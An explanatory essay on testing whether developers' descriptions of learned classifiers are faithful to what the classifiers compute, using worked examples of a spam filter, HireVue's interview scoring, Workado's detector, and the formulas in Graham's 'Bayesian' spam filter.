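# Checking whether developers' descriptions of learned classifiers match what the classifiers compute

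## What a faithful description of a classifier is

A learned classifier is a program that assigns inputs to classes using weights set by training on labelled examples. Spam filters are a familiar example. People label thousands of messages as spam or legitimate, and a training procedure adjusts the filter's weights so that its output matches those labels as often as possible. The filter then sorts mail that nobody has labelled. Lenders use similar classifiers on loan applications, and hospitals use them on scans.

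Most classifiers come with a description, which is whatever the developer says about how the classifier uses its inputs, whether in documentation, a paper, a label, an interview or a legal filing. People who cannot read the program rely on this description, and sometimes the law entitles them to. A US lender that refuses credit, for example, must state its principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) quotes the official interpretation of that rule, under which the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A description can fall short of this standard even if nobody lied. Checking it requires comparing it with the program, and some agreement on what counts as a match.

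### A filter with three inputs

Suppose a spam filter takes three inputs from each message: the number of links, whether the word "free" appears, and whether the sender is in the recipient's address book. Training has given each input a weight, the number by which the model multiplies it:

score = 0.8 × (number of links) + 1.5 × (1 if "free" appears, otherwise 0) − 2.0 × (1 if the sender is known, otherwise 0)

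The filter marks a message as spam when its score reaches 2.0. A stranger's message with two links and the word "free" scores 1.6 + 1.5 − 0 = 3.1, so it goes to the spam folder. The same message from a colleague in the address book scores 1.1 and goes to the inbox.

A developer could describe this filter in many ways, and the statements would fall into five kinds.

| Kind of claim | What the developer might say | How it compares with the filter |
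|---|---|---|
| Which inputs the filter uses | "It looks at links, wording and the sender" | True, though "wording" comes down to one word |
| How much each input counts | "The sender matters most" | True of the weights, false of many messages |
| The shape of the dependence | "More than three links is suspicious" | False: every link adds 0.8, with no step at three |
| How the inputs combine | "Mail from your contacts always gets through" | False: six links from a contact score 4.8 − 2.0 = 2.8 |
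| What training used, and for what purpose | "Trained on office mail, for offices" | The formula cannot settle it |

Statements about how much an input counts are easy to get wrong, because "counts" can refer to the input's weight or to the points it contributes to a message's score. The sender has the largest weight, but a message with three links gets 2.4 points from its links alone, more than a known sender can take away. Claims about how inputs are combined are often made in a single, easily missed word, such as "always" or "Bayesian". Paul Graham called his spam filter Bayesian, which names a rule for combining evidence. The evidence for claims about training, however, is outside the finished program, in the records of how the developer made it.

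### Faithful, plausible and accurate

A description is faithful if it matches what the classifier computes, and plausible if people find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers building explanations for language-processing software to distinguish the two, which they often conflated. One of their examples is a system in which a separate component, trained on explanations written by people, writes an explanation for each prediction. This training makes the explanations convincing but doesn't make them reflect how the system made the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that the worst case may be a plausible but unfaithful explanation shown to a judge, who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend (COMPAS is the best-known tool that makes such predictions) and assumes the accompanying reasons are the ones the model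 used.

They also imagine a tool that highlights the supposedly important words in a text. It highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would do better at their task with this tool, because nonsensical highlighting would warn them of errors. Yet the highlighting would have nothing to do with how the classifier reached its output. So a useful explanation is not necessarily faithful either.

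Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that human judgement of an explanation's quality should not be part of a test of faithfulness, because people able to judge it would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. This seems a little strong for a filter with three weights, where anyone can compare the leaflet with the formula. But they are right that we shouldn't judge a description by how sensible it sounds, since "mail from your contacts always gets through" would sound sensible even if it were false. They also treat a developer's claim that a model is interpretable by design as something that somebody still has to verify.

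Most verification relies on inspection or ablation. Inspection means reading a classifier's code, formula, learned weights or internal activations (the intermediate numbers a neural network computes). Ablation means removing, replacing or scrambling an input or component and measuring what changes.

Whether a description is faithful is also separate from whether the classifier is accurate. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, distinguish reliability, where a model's predictions match what happens in the world, from faithfulness, where an explanation matches the model. The formula above would be a faithful description of the three-input filter even if the filter missed half the spam, and a leaflet can misdescribe an excellent filter. Oh and Jin add that a faithful explanation of a reliable model still does not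 show how the world works. A large weight on links in an accurate filter shows that links helped to predict the labels, which may only mean that spammers of the period often used links.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports experiments suggesting that training a model to use the right evidence does not necessarily make its explanations faithful. The experiments used a planted shortcut, an input pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the developer says the classifier relies on. One training method could make models more robust to changes in the shortcut while making their explanations less faithful by the measure used. Other methods improved the plausibility of explanations more consistently than their faithfulness. The paper also notes that a more faithful explanation shows the model's current decision process more clearly, but that process may still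 rely on the wrong evidence.

### How close a match has to be

Few descriptions match a program exactly. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation is an approximation, so it loses information by definition and will always differ from the model on some inputs. Researchers who look for such inputs will therefore always find them, and learn little by doing so. Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking for which models and tasks, or for which regions of the input space, an explanation is faithful enough to use. This is persuasive for summaries and rough weightings. It is less of a defense for a developer who writes "always", "never" or "only", because one counterexample refutes such a statement.

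*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) offers a way to measure how faithful an explanation is. Its definition specifies a set of changes to the input and a tolerance, and an explanation is faithful if it predicts the effect of each change to within that tolerance. Suppose the developer of the three-input filter rounds the weight on links from 0.8 to 1. The rounded formula is then off by 0.2 for every link. With a tolerance of half a point, it is faithful for messages with up to two links, but for a newsletter with ten links it is off by two full points. It can also get the outcome wrong. For a known sender with four links and no "free", it gives 2.0, which means spam, when the filter's real score is 1.2. The definition also requires that training covered the altered inputs, presumably because a model's response to something unlike anything in its training would reveal little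 about how it normally works.

A tolerance is useful only once the meaning of the description is clear, and ordinary language often leaves it ambiguous. For example, the statement that the filter blocked the stranger's message because of its links could mean that the links were necessary for blocking it or that they were sufficient. The message scored 3.1. Without the links the score falls to 1.5 and the message arrives, so they were necessary. But the message also arrives with the links alone, which score 1.6, so the statement is false if it means they were sufficient. Shanklin and colleagues show that the measures researchers use can disagree in the same way. One standard measure, comprehensiveness, is how far the model's score drops when the inputs named in an explanation are removed. Another, sufficiency, is how much of the score remains when only those inputs are kept. The two can rank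 the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, and so can a third measure, based on whether an explanation predicts the size of score changes.

They argue that faithfulness is a form of accuracy, and that accuracy requires a definite claim to assess. If they are right, no research will find a single correct measure, and the choice of measure has to depend on what people use the explanation for. The credit rules narrow that choice only partly. The official interpretation gives two acceptable ways for a lender to pick its reasons. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below either the average of applicants who barely passed or the average of all applicants. The two methods could produce different reasons for the same refusal.

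Some standards of faithfulness are looser than a numerical tolerance, and others are stricter. According to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), people who have read a faithful explanation should be better at guessing the model's output for similar cases than people who have not, which can be tested without access to the program. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) separates behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation also follows the model's internal steps. If a filter looked up every score in a long table but gave the same outputs as one that added up points, saying that it adds up points would be faithful only in the behavioural sense. That is probably enough for someone whose mail went missing, but an engineer who has to repair the filter also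 needs to know the steps.

### Why developers misdescribe their own classifiers

The developers of a learned classifier can be wrong about what it computes, because they choose the inputs and the training data, but training sets the weights. If most messages with the word "free" also contain many links, training can put the weight on either input with little loss of accuracy. A developer who supplied both inputs cannot tell from the design which one the filter relies on.

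*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found, for models across many domains, that important aspects of a model's decisions depended on arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets the initial weights. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) compares two collections of models that all perform nearly as well as the best, one from a single family of models and one from several families. It measures an input's importance by how much scrambling that input harms performance, which is a different quantity from a weight. For one input, most models in the single-family collection showed a relative importance close to zero or close to one, while most in the mixed collection showed one between 0.25 and 0.6. Models can even agree on a case but base the decision on different things, which *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*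 (2026) calls decision-basis multiplicity. A faithful description of a model may therefore become false when the developer retrains the model, even if nothing else changes.

Descriptions also fail to match code for more ordinary reasons. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collects 92 real mismatches between machine-learning papers and their code, excluding plain bugs. In 55% of them, the code did something different from what the paper described. In the rest, either the paper left out an important component of the code or the code lacked a step that the paper described. One paper described a network that scales and shifts its signals by two learned quantities, but the code first squeezed both into the range from 0 to 1. Baumgärtner and Gurevych attribute such mismatches to three causes: the writer was not the engineer, the writer simplified for readability, or the engineer changed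 the code later and nobody updated the text. They gathered cases that other people had already reported, so their total doesn't show how common the problem is.

Other descriptions were guesses from the start. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) criticize papers that present speculation as explanation. Their main example is batch normalization, a technique for rescaling the signals inside a neural network. The paper that introduced it attributed its success to reducing "internal covariate shift", roughly the change in those signals' distribution during training, but never specified how to measure that change. Later work suggested that the explanation may be wrong, but by then other authors were repeating it as well known. Steinhardt also faults himself for claiming, without an experiment to measure the effect, that irrelevant inputs give attackers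 more room.

A related habit is to introduce several improvements together without running the ablations that would show which one produced the gain. Lipton and Steinhardt suspect that reviewers, journalists and investors reward a good story, though they label this part of their argument as speculation too. They accept speculation as long as it is labeled. They also concede that a famous image-recognition paper combined several techniques without ablations, and that waiting for the experiments might not have been worth the delay, even though some of the techniques turned out to be unnecessary. They advise authors to ask whether they would rely on an explanation to make predictions or to get a system working. Developers could ask the same about the explanations in their product leaflets.

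Some descriptions are far from faithful because their purpose is to sell the classifier. Workado, an Arizona company, sold a classifier that labels text as human-written or AI-written. The company claimed on its website that the detector looks for repetitive wording, a generic tone and a lack of natural flow, that its training material included blog posts and Wikipedia entries, and that it was 98.3% accurate. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged in its complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* (2025), that Workado had neither built nor trained the model. Sivesind and Winje, students in Norway, had made it for an undergraduate thesis and put it online. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and report 98.4% accuracy for their best models on such abstracts. According to the complaint, the best accuracy on non-academic text was 74.5%, and the model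 recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written passages.

When the FTC announced the proposed settlement, it gave 53 percent as the corrected accuracy rate on general-purpose content, but in its own complaint that figure is the share of AI-written text that the model caught. The agency made a similar allegation about training data against IntelliVision, a seller of facial-recognition software. The company claimed to have used millions of faces, but the FTC put the number at about 100,000 people plus computer-made variants of their pictures. The one formal charge against Workado concerned its accuracy figure, so the commission did not have to decide whether repetitive wording or a generic tone affects the detector's output.

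## Turning a description into claims that can be tested

HireVue sells software that records job interviews and scores the candidates. In 2019 its chief industrial-organizational psychologist, Nathan Mondragon, told the Washington Post that "facial action units", the facial movements the software detected in the video, could make up 29 percent of a person's score. The candidate's words and tone of voice made up the rest, according to the Post's report, which the Press Herald reprinted. In January 2021 the company's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, gave much lower figures. She said that nonverbal data contributed about 0.25 percent of a model's predictive power in most cases, and 4 percent for roles with a lot of customer contact (Kahn, 2021, *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*).

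The 2019 figure is more than 100 times the usual figure from 2021, but both could be right because they describe different quantities. Mondragon was describing what went into the score, while Zuloaga was describing how much nonverbal data improved the company's predictions. Her post, *Industry leadership* (Zuloaga, 2021), refers to the "additional predictive power" of nonverbal data when added to language data. An input can contribute a lot to the score and still add almost nothing to the predictions if other inputs carry the same information. Zuloaga told SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, that what people say and what their face does often "align closely". If candidates who talk warmly about customers usually smile while doing so, training can put the weight on either the words or the smiles, as it can with links and the word "free" in spam.

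Nobody can test the statement that an input "makes up N percent of the score" without knowing what the percentage is a percentage of. At least six definitions are reasonable, and for the same input in the same model they can give figures from 3 to 48 percent.

### A model with two overlapping inputs

Suppose an interview model has only two inputs, a rating of the candidate's words (x1) and a rating of the candidate's face (x2). Both are standardized, which means that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across candidates. Their correlation is 0.9, so candidates who do well on one nearly always do well on the other. The model is:

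score = 0.6 × x1 + 0.4 × x2

These numbers are invented, and HireVue's real models drew on thousands of inputs, but two are enough to show the problem. Most of the measures below compare something with the variance of the score, which is the average squared distance of candidates' scores from the mean. Here it is:

Var(score) = 0.6² + 0.4² + 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 + 0.16 + 0.432 = 0.952

The simplest way to measure an input's share is to read the coefficients (another name for the weights). A raw coefficient is the change in the score when one input rises by one unit and the others stay the same. It depends on the units. A spam filter that counted links in tens would need a weight of 8 instead of 0.8 to give the same scores. A standardized coefficient removes this dependence:

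standardized coefficient = raw coefficient × SD(input) / SD(score)

where SD is the standard deviation. This can reverse an order of importance. In the three-input spam filter described earlier, the known sender had the largest raw weight, at 2.0 points. But if the number of links has a standard deviation of 3, and half of all mail comes from known senders (a standard deviation of 0.5), links come out ahead by 2.4 to 1.0 before both are divided by the same SD(score). In the interview model both inputs already have the same spread, so the face has 40 percent of the coefficients on either version. This is probably what most people would understand by "makes up 40 percent of the score".

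Someone might instead mean that the face accounts for a share of the differences between candidates' scores. The sum above has a term for the words (0.36), a term for the face (0.16), and a term of 0.432 that exists only because the two go together. That last term is 45 percent of the variance and doesn't belong to either input. If the developer leaves it out, the face's share is 0.16 / 0.952, or 16.8 percent. If the developer splits it equally, the share is 39.5 percent, and if the face gets all of it, 62.2 percent. The equal split has a standard formula:

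share of variance = Cov(coefficient × input, score) / Var(score)

where Cov is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities vary together. The shares on this formula always add up to 100 percent, which makes it look more like a fact about the model than it is. Splitting the overlap equally is a convention.

### Changing an input without retraining

Ablation gives other answers. In permutation importance, the tester shuffles one input among the candidates, so that each candidate keeps their own words but gets somebody else's face, and then runs the same model again. The mean squared change in the score, as a share of its variance, is:

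permutation importance = 2 × coefficient² × Var(input) / Var(score)

The face's permutation importance is 2 × 0.16 / 0.952, or 33.6 percent. The factor of 2 appears because the difference between two unrelated candidates has twice the variance of either one. Researchers often measure the loss of accuracy instead of the change in the score. With squared error, the two are equal if the model's errors are unrelated to its inputs. The figure for the words is 75.6 percent, which brings the total to 109 percent. A developer who reports permutation importance as a "share" of the score is therefore using the wrong word or has rescaled the figures without saying so.

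Mean replacement is a gentler change. The tester gives every candidate the average face and leaves the rest alone:

effect of mean replacement = coefficient² × Var(input) / Var(score)

Setting the face to its average gives 16.8 percent, half the result of shuffling. Averaging removes the variation between faces, whereas shuffling replaces each candidate's face with another candidate's. The two figures measure the effects of different interventions, so neither is more correct than the other. Both can mislead when the altered inputs look unlike any real candidate.

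### Fitting the model again

So far the model has kept its weights. In a retraining ablation the developer takes the face away and fits the model again, which lets the words take over some of its work. Because the correlation is 0.9, the best guess at a candidate's face rating from the words alone is 0.9 × x1. The refitted model is therefore:

new score = 0.6 × x1 + 0.4 × 0.9 × x1 = 0.96 × x1

The weight on the words rises from 0.6 to 0.96, and the only thing lost is the part of the face rating that the words could not predict:

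loss after refitting = coefficient² × Var(input) × (1 − correlation²) / Var(score)

Removing the input loses 0.16 × 0.19 / 0.952, or 3.2 percent, of the variance in the scores. A model without it therefore still reproduces 96.8 percent of the variance, even though the input has 40 percent of the coefficients.

This is the measure closest to what Zuloaga described, although hers concerned predicting an outcome, not the score itself. The difference matters because no interview model predicts its outcome very well. Richard Landers, an organizational psychologist who audited HireVue's assessments in 2020, found that the company reported an average correlation of 0.47 between its predictions and outcomes such as job performance and turnover, across 20 studies. HireVue (2021) published his summary. If the two-input score is the best possible linear predictor of an outcome and has that correlation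 with it, the score explains 22.1 percent of the variance in the outcome. Without the face, it explains 21.4 percent, and the correlation falls from 0.47 to 0.462. A developer could honestly report this result as a loss of 3.2 percent of the explained variance, 0.7 percentage points of the total variance, or 0.008 in the correlation.

How much an input adds to the others is also very different from how much it can explain alone. In the example, a model using only the face would reproduce 92.8 percent of the variance in the scores. The best-known figure from *Hire Me*, a study of real interviews for a marketing job, is that nonverbal behavior explained 36.2 percent of the variance in hirability scores, mostly through the applicant's voice and the interviewer's visible behavior. Even if that is true, it doesn't measure how much nonverbal behavior would add for someone who already had a transcript.

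The Shapley value is a compromise between what an input does alone and what it adds last. It comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. The developer imagines adding the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each contributes when it arrives. If v(S) is how much of the variance a model refitted with the set of inputs S recovers, then for the face:

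Shapley value of x2 = ½ × [v(x2) − v(nothing)] + ½ × [v(x1 and x2) − v(x1)]

That is half of 92.8 percent plus half of 3.2 percent, or 48.0 percent. The words get the other 52.0 percent. With more inputs, the average covers more orders.

Shapley values always add up to the total, which makes them attractive for descriptions in percentages. But they depend on what the developer does with the inputs that have not yet been added. If the developer sets those to their averages instead of refitting, the face gets 39.5 percent, the same as under the equal split of the variance. With refitting, the face would get half of 0.9², or 40.5 percent, even if the model were score = x1 and ignored the face, because the face can stand in for the words when it is added first. So a Shapley value computed with refitting can't show that a model uses an input, which is often what people want to know.

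If the two ratings were uncorrelated, most of these differences would disappear. The variance share, mean replacement, refitting and both Shapley values would all give 30.8 percent. But the coefficients would still give 40 percent and shuffling would give 61.5 percent. Developers of models with uncorrelated inputs therefore have to define their percentages too.

### Which measure suits which claim

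| What the developer might say | Suitable measure | Words (x1) | Face (x2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The formula gives the face 40 percent of the weight" | Standardized coefficients | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| "The face accounts for 40 percent of the differences in scores" | Share of variance, overlap split equally | 60.5% | 39.5% |
| "Scores would change a lot if we mixed up the faces" | Permutation importance | 75.6% | 33.6% |
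| "Scores would change little if we gave everyone an average face" | Mean replacement | 37.8% | 16.8% |
| "We could build a model without the face and lose very little" | Loss after refitting | 7.2% | 3.2% |
| "The face deserves about half the credit for what the inputs explain" | Shapley value with refitting | 52.0% | 48.0% |

A company deciding whether to keep an unpopular feature should look at how much performance the model loses when refitted without it. HireVue faced this decision, and its chief executive, Kevin Parker, told Kahn that, given public concern about bias, visual analysis "wasn't worth the incremental value". A candidate needs to know how the model that scored them used their face, even if a different model could have managed without it. Permutation or mean replacement comes closer to answering this, but both give averages across candidates. To find out how their face affected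 their own score, a candidate needs that score recalculated with different facial data.

A small loss after refitting doesn't mean that few people are affected, either. Suppose the employer in the example interviews the top fifth of candidates, and that both ratings follow a normal distribution. If the company refits the model without the face, about one in ten of the people in the top fifth will drop out. The scores have lost only 3.2 percent of their variance, but a small change in score can move someone near the cutoff across it. This seems to me the main reason not to answer a candidate's worry with a figure for predictive power.

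### What would settle the HireVue case

Overlap between words and faces can explain part of the gap between HireVue's two figures, but probably not all of it. In a two-input model where the face has 29 percent of the total coefficient weight, refitting without the face lowers performance by 4 percent if the correlation between the inputs is about 0.76. That is high but imaginable for jobs where smiling goes with friendly talk. For performance to fall by only 0.25 percent, the correlation has to be about 0.985, and faces and words are unlikely to match that closely.

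Other differences could explain the rest of the gap. Mondragon said that facial movements "can" make up 29 percent, which suggests a high value among many models, whereas Zuloaga gave a figure for most cases. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a nonprofit that complained about HireVue to the Federal Trade Commission in November 2019, says in *In re HireVue* that the company put facial expressions at 10 to 30 percent of a score. The models also changed. Parker told SHRM that the visual components contributed less over time, which the company credits to advances in language processing. The groups of inputs may have differed too, since Mondragon counted tone of voice separately from the face, while "nonverbal data" could include both. That would make the gap harder to explain, because the smaller figure would then cover more inputs.

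Even the word "score" is unclear. A HireVue help page defines the assessment score as a percentile ranking, so a candidate with a score of 75 did better than 75 percent of the others. That 75 can't be divided into points for the face and points for the words, so Mondragon's percentage must refer either to some number from which the ranking is computed or to an average effect across candidates.

HireVue had earlier told the public, in *HireVue's Commitment to Fair and Unbiased Hiring*, that facial expressions were a very small percentage of the characteristics its model reviewed. This percentage is a share of the number of inputs. If 250 of 25,000 inputs came from the face, they would be 1 percent of the inputs but could still have 29 percent of the weight.

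To settle the matter, someone would need one particular model from 2019 and the inputs it received for a set of real candidates. They could then calculate the coefficients and run the permutation and mean replacement tests in an afternoon. To calculate the predictive figure, they would also need the outcomes the model was supposed to predict and a second model, fitted on the same data without the facial inputs.

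They would also have to ask which outcome HireVue meant. In 2019 its chief technology officer told the Washington Post that the company matched interviews to the past performance of an employer's current workers. A year later, Landers described models that predict the average rating human evaluators give to an interview. Evaluators who watch a video may well respond to a smile that has no bearing on the job, so facial expressions could help predict their ratings without helping to predict sales. Landers also noted that the company's summary of its validity studies did not describe the outcome measures in enough detail.

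Parker told SHRM that HireVue could publish its algorithms but that this would not help, because it had thousands of customized models that were not interchangeable. This is a fair objection to publishing one model as representative of the rest, but it applies equally to quoting one percentage for all of them. The company could have published the range of percentages.

HireVue stopped using facial analysis in March 2020, according to SHRM, and announced the change in January 2021. Zuloaga wrote that the company had removed visual analysis from its new assessment models, so it is unclear how long employers kept using the old ones. The change ended the argument about the feature but did not settle what the 29 percent had meant.

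### A template for a testable claim

A claim is ready to test when it specifies a model version, a population, a quantity, a tolerance and a result that would refute it. Here are two of HireVue's statements with the missing details added. The details in the first column of answers are invented because the company never supplied them.

| | "Facial movements make up 29 percent of the score" | "The AI relies only on what the candidate says" |
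|---|---|---|
| Model version | One employer's model for sales staff, as of October 2019 | The current model for one competency, such as adaptability |
| Population | Everyone who applied for that job in 2019 | Candidates whose answers the AI scores |
| Quantity | Mean squared change in the score after mean replacement of all facial inputs, divided by the score's variance | Difference in score between two recordings with the same transcript |
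| Tolerance | 3 percentage points either way | None |
| Refuting result | Below 26 percent or above 32 percent | One pair of recordings with different scores |

The version matters because an update can make an accurate description false. HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement* reports general updates about once a year, and customers can also change how much each competency counts. Money Talks News' *It's a 'Paradox'* reports that by 2026 HireVue was building its interview technology on another company's large language model.

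A feature's measured importance can depend on the population, even when the model stays the same. If the interview model from the example scored a group in which words and faces had a correlation of only 0.5, the face's share of the coefficients would stay at 40 percent. But the loss after refitting would rise from 3.2 to 15.8 percent, and the effect of mean replacement from 16.8 to 21.1 percent. A developer who measured importance on applicants for office jobs may therefore be wrong about applicants for shop work.

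A testable claim has to define the inputs it refers to. HireVue said it did not use facial recognition, by which it meant identifying people by their faces, and openly acknowledged analyzing expressions. EPIC called the denial deceptive because the Federal Trade Commission's definition of facial recognition includes technology that analyzes faces to predict expression or emotion. Both sides agreed on what the software did, so no experiment could have resolved the dispute.

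How far a result may differ from the claim depends on the claim's wording and the sample size. A rounded percentage should get a few points of leeway, and at least as much as the result varies when the tester repeats the shuffling or draws a different sample of candidates. A claim that uses the word "only" should get no leeway. The tester should write down which results would refute the claim before running any tests. Otherwise a developer who said 40 percent can look through the six measures afterwards and pick one that comes out close.

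The 2025 statement is much easier to test than the one from 2019. It excludes video, facial expressions, body language and tone of voice, so an actor could record the same answer twice, once smiling and once scowling, and compare the scores. An accent can still change the score if it causes a mistake in the transcript. HireVue's system first turns speech into text using software from Rev.ai, and HireVue reports that this software gets up to 10 percent of words wrong, depending on the group of applicants. HireVue's *Better hiring science means better hiring results* states more carefully that the AI analyzes the transcript of what a candidate says. If two recordings with different accents produced different transcripts and different scores, that would not refute this version, but the candidate whose words the software got wrong would have good reason to reject the claim that it scored only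 what they said.

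## How Graham's spam filter differed from its "Bayesian" description

HireVue never published a model, so nobody outside the company could recompute its percentages. The spam filter that the programmer Paul Graham wrote in 2002 is much easier to check, because he printed the code for its two central formulas in *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002). In the same essay, he described the method as Bayesian and contrasted it with filters that add up points for suspicious features. He wrote that nobody knows what such a score means, whereas the Bayesian approach "assigns an actual probability".

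Readers can check the "Bayesian" description by hand. If it is accurate, the formula combines evidence by Bayes' rule, and its output is the probability that a message is spam.

### From token counts to a score

Graham began with about 4,000 spam messages and about 4,000 legitimate ones, or ham. His program splits every message, including the headers and any HTML code, into tokens. A token is a run of letters, digits, dashes, apostrophes and dollar signs. The program ignores the difference between upper and lower case and skips tokens that consist only of digits. It then follows these steps:

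1. It counts how often each token occurs in the spam (b) and in the ham, and doubles the ham count (g).
2. If g + b is at least 5, it calculates a spam probability for the token, capping each of the two ratios at 1: p = (b / number of spams) / (b / number of spams + g / number of hams)
3. It raises any p below .01 to .01 and lowers any p above .99 to .99.
4. When a new message arrives, it looks up the message's tokens, gives unknown ones a p of .4, and picks the fifteen whose p is furthest from .5 in either direction.
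5. It combines those fifteen: score = (p1 × … × p15) / (p1 × … × p15 + (1 − p1) × … × (1 − p15))
6. If the score is above .9, it treats the message as spam.

For a wider audience, Graham (2002), in *Will Filters Kill Spam?*, used the token "cash", which in his example occurs in 200 of 1,000 spams and 3 of 500 hams:

p = (200/1000) / (200/1000 + 3/500) = 0.2 / 0.206 = .971

This simplified account leaves out the doubling. With the ham count doubled from 3 to 6, the result is lower:

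p = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.012) = .943

The share of spam among the messages that contain "cash" is 200 out of 203, or .985, which differs from both figures. The example has twice as many spams as hams, and the formula corrects for this by dividing each count by the size of its class. Graham found by trial and error that doubling the ham counts helped avoid false positives (ham marked as spam), which he considered far worse than false negatives (spam let through).

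Graham's prose and code also differ in other ways. He wrote that he considers only words that occur more than five times in total, but the code also accepts words that occur exactly five times. He defined p as the probability that an email containing the token is spam, but the program counts occurrences, not emails. If 20 spams used "cash" ten times each, p would be .943, the same as if 200 spams used it once each. Counting emails instead would give .625 for the 20 spams.

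Graham also wrote that the Bayesian approach considers all the evidence in an email, which is wrong as a description of what his program combines. The program reads the whole message, but only fifteen tokens affect the score. *Better Bayesian Filtering* (Graham, 2003) gives sensible reasons for this limit. A filter that used every token would tend to miss long spams in which someone tells their life story before the sales pitch, and spammers could fool it by adding a block of random text.

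### Whether the formula follows Bayes' rule

The best-known objection to the formula came from Tim Peters, a developer of the Python programming language who was testing a filter based on Graham's. He wrote to the Python developers' mailing list on 22 August 2002, under a subject line that named the file he was working on. Peters (2002), in *python/nondist/sandbox/spambayes GBayes.py,1.7,1.8*, worked through the case of two words. Let S mean that a message is spam, N that it is ham, and X and Y that it contains the first and the second word. Bayes' rule gives:

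P(S | X and Y) = P(S) × P(X and Y | S) / [P(S) × P(X and Y | S) + P(N) × P(X and Y | N)]

P(S) and P(N) are the priors, the shares of spam and ham in the mail before anyone looks at the words. P(X and Y | S) is the share of spams that contain both words. It is hard to estimate for every combination of words, so the method known as naive Bayes makes a simplifying assumption. Among spams, knowing that a message contains X says nothing about whether it contains Y, and the same holds among hams. Each joint probability then becomes a product:

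P(S | X and Y) = P(S) × P(X | S) × P(Y | S) / [P(S) × P(X | S) × P(Y | S) + P(N) × P(X | N) × P(Y | N)]

Peters pointed out that Graham's combining step starts from probabilities in the other direction. It uses P(S | X), the chance that a message with the word is spam, and not P(X | S), the chance that a spam contains the word. Bayes' rule converts one into the other, since P(X | S) = P(S | X) × P(X) / P(S). After this substitution, P(X) and P(Y) cancel out:

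P(S | X and Y) = [P(S | X) × P(S | Y) / P(S)] / [P(S | X) × P(S | Y) / P(S) + P(N | X) × P(N | Y) / P(N)]

Graham's formula has the same form but lacks the divisions by P(S) and P(N). Peters concluded that it agrees with naive Bayes only if half of all mail is spam. He advised people to train the filter on roughly equal numbers of spam and ham. He also guessed that Graham received twice as much ham as spam and had doubled the ham counts to make up for the missing terms.

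If Peters is right, the error grows quickly with the number of tokens. The mathematics notes *bayesian filtering* prove the general formula, which multiplies the product of the (1 − p) terms by (P(S) / P(N))^(n − 1), where n is the number of words. With fifteen words and one spam for every two hams, that factor is 1/16,384.

Graham's explanation of the formula contains this error. In *Probability*, he supposes that being over seven feet tall indicates with 60 percent probability that someone is a basketball player, and that carrying a basketball indicates it with 72 percent. He combines the two into 79.4 percent. But if only 1 percent of people are basketball players, each piece of evidence is very strong, because the first raises the chance from 1 to 60 percent and the second from 1 to 72. If the two are also independent in the sense that naive Bayes requires, the correct answer is 99.7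 percent.

The filter itself escapes the objection, because its token probabilities are not the P(S | X) of a real mailbox. Without the doubling, and if each message counts once, dividing by the size of each class gives:

p(X) = P(X | S) / [P(X | S) + P(X | N)]

This is the chance that a message containing X is spam in a world where half of all mail is spam. Putting two such probabilities into Graham's combining formula gives:

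p(X) × p(Y) / [p(X) × p(Y) + (1 − p(X)) × (1 − p(Y))] = P(X | S) × P(Y | S) / [P(X | S) × P(Y | S) + P(X | N) × P(Y | N)]

The right-hand side is exactly naive Bayes with both priors set to one half. Nothing is missing, because both steps use the same prior. Training on unequal numbers of spam and ham therefore does not cause the distortion that Peters described. (His advice may still have been good. The project that grew out of his work, SpamBayes, later found that unbalanced training caused problems in its own filter.)

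Peters had recognised the equal weighting by September. Robinson (2002), in *First result from Gary Robinson's ideas*, quotes a message in which Peters supposes that "Nigeria" appears in 50 of 100 spams and 50 of 200 hams. Half the messages with the word are spam, but Graham's method, leaving aside the doubling, gives a spam probability of 2/3, because the word is twice as common among spams as among hams. Peters expected this to help in practice because people would probably keep adding new spam to the training data but stop adding ham, making the mix there a poor guide to the mix in their mail.

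Graham stated the assumption himself, though not in the body of the original essay. *Plan for Spam FAQ* says that the algorithm ignores the prior and treats spam and ham as equally likely. In January 2003 he explained that the proportion of spam in his mail varied so much, even from hour to hour, that an overall figure seemed worthless. He thought including the prior might help someone whose proportion of spam was consistently very high or very low.

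The objection is partly right, because a score based on equal priors is the wrong probability for anyone whose mail is not half spam. Multiplying the odds by P(S) / P(N) corrects it. A score of .9, Graham's cutoff, means odds of 9 to 1. For someone whose mail is 10 percent spam, the corrected odds are 9 × 1/9, so a message that just reaches the cutoff is as likely to be ham as spam. For someone whose mail is 90 percent spam, the same score means a probability of 98.8 percent. The correction matters much less for extreme scores, and most of Graham's scores were extreme. A score of .9999 still means a probability of 99.9 percent for the person with 10 percent spam.

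Doubling the ham counts could not have been a good substitute for the prior. If ham outnumbered spam by two to one, the correct adjustment would halve the odds of spam once per message. Doubling the ham counts halves them once for every token that appears in both classes, unless the caps or limits prevent it, so ten such tokens reduce the odds by a factor of 1,024. Graham also turned out not to need a substitute, because he received about as much ham as spam, according to a later report by Peters that Robinson (2002) quotes in *Mozilla and summary of bayes calcs*. Peters had also briefly tried adding the priors, with no clear gain or loss.

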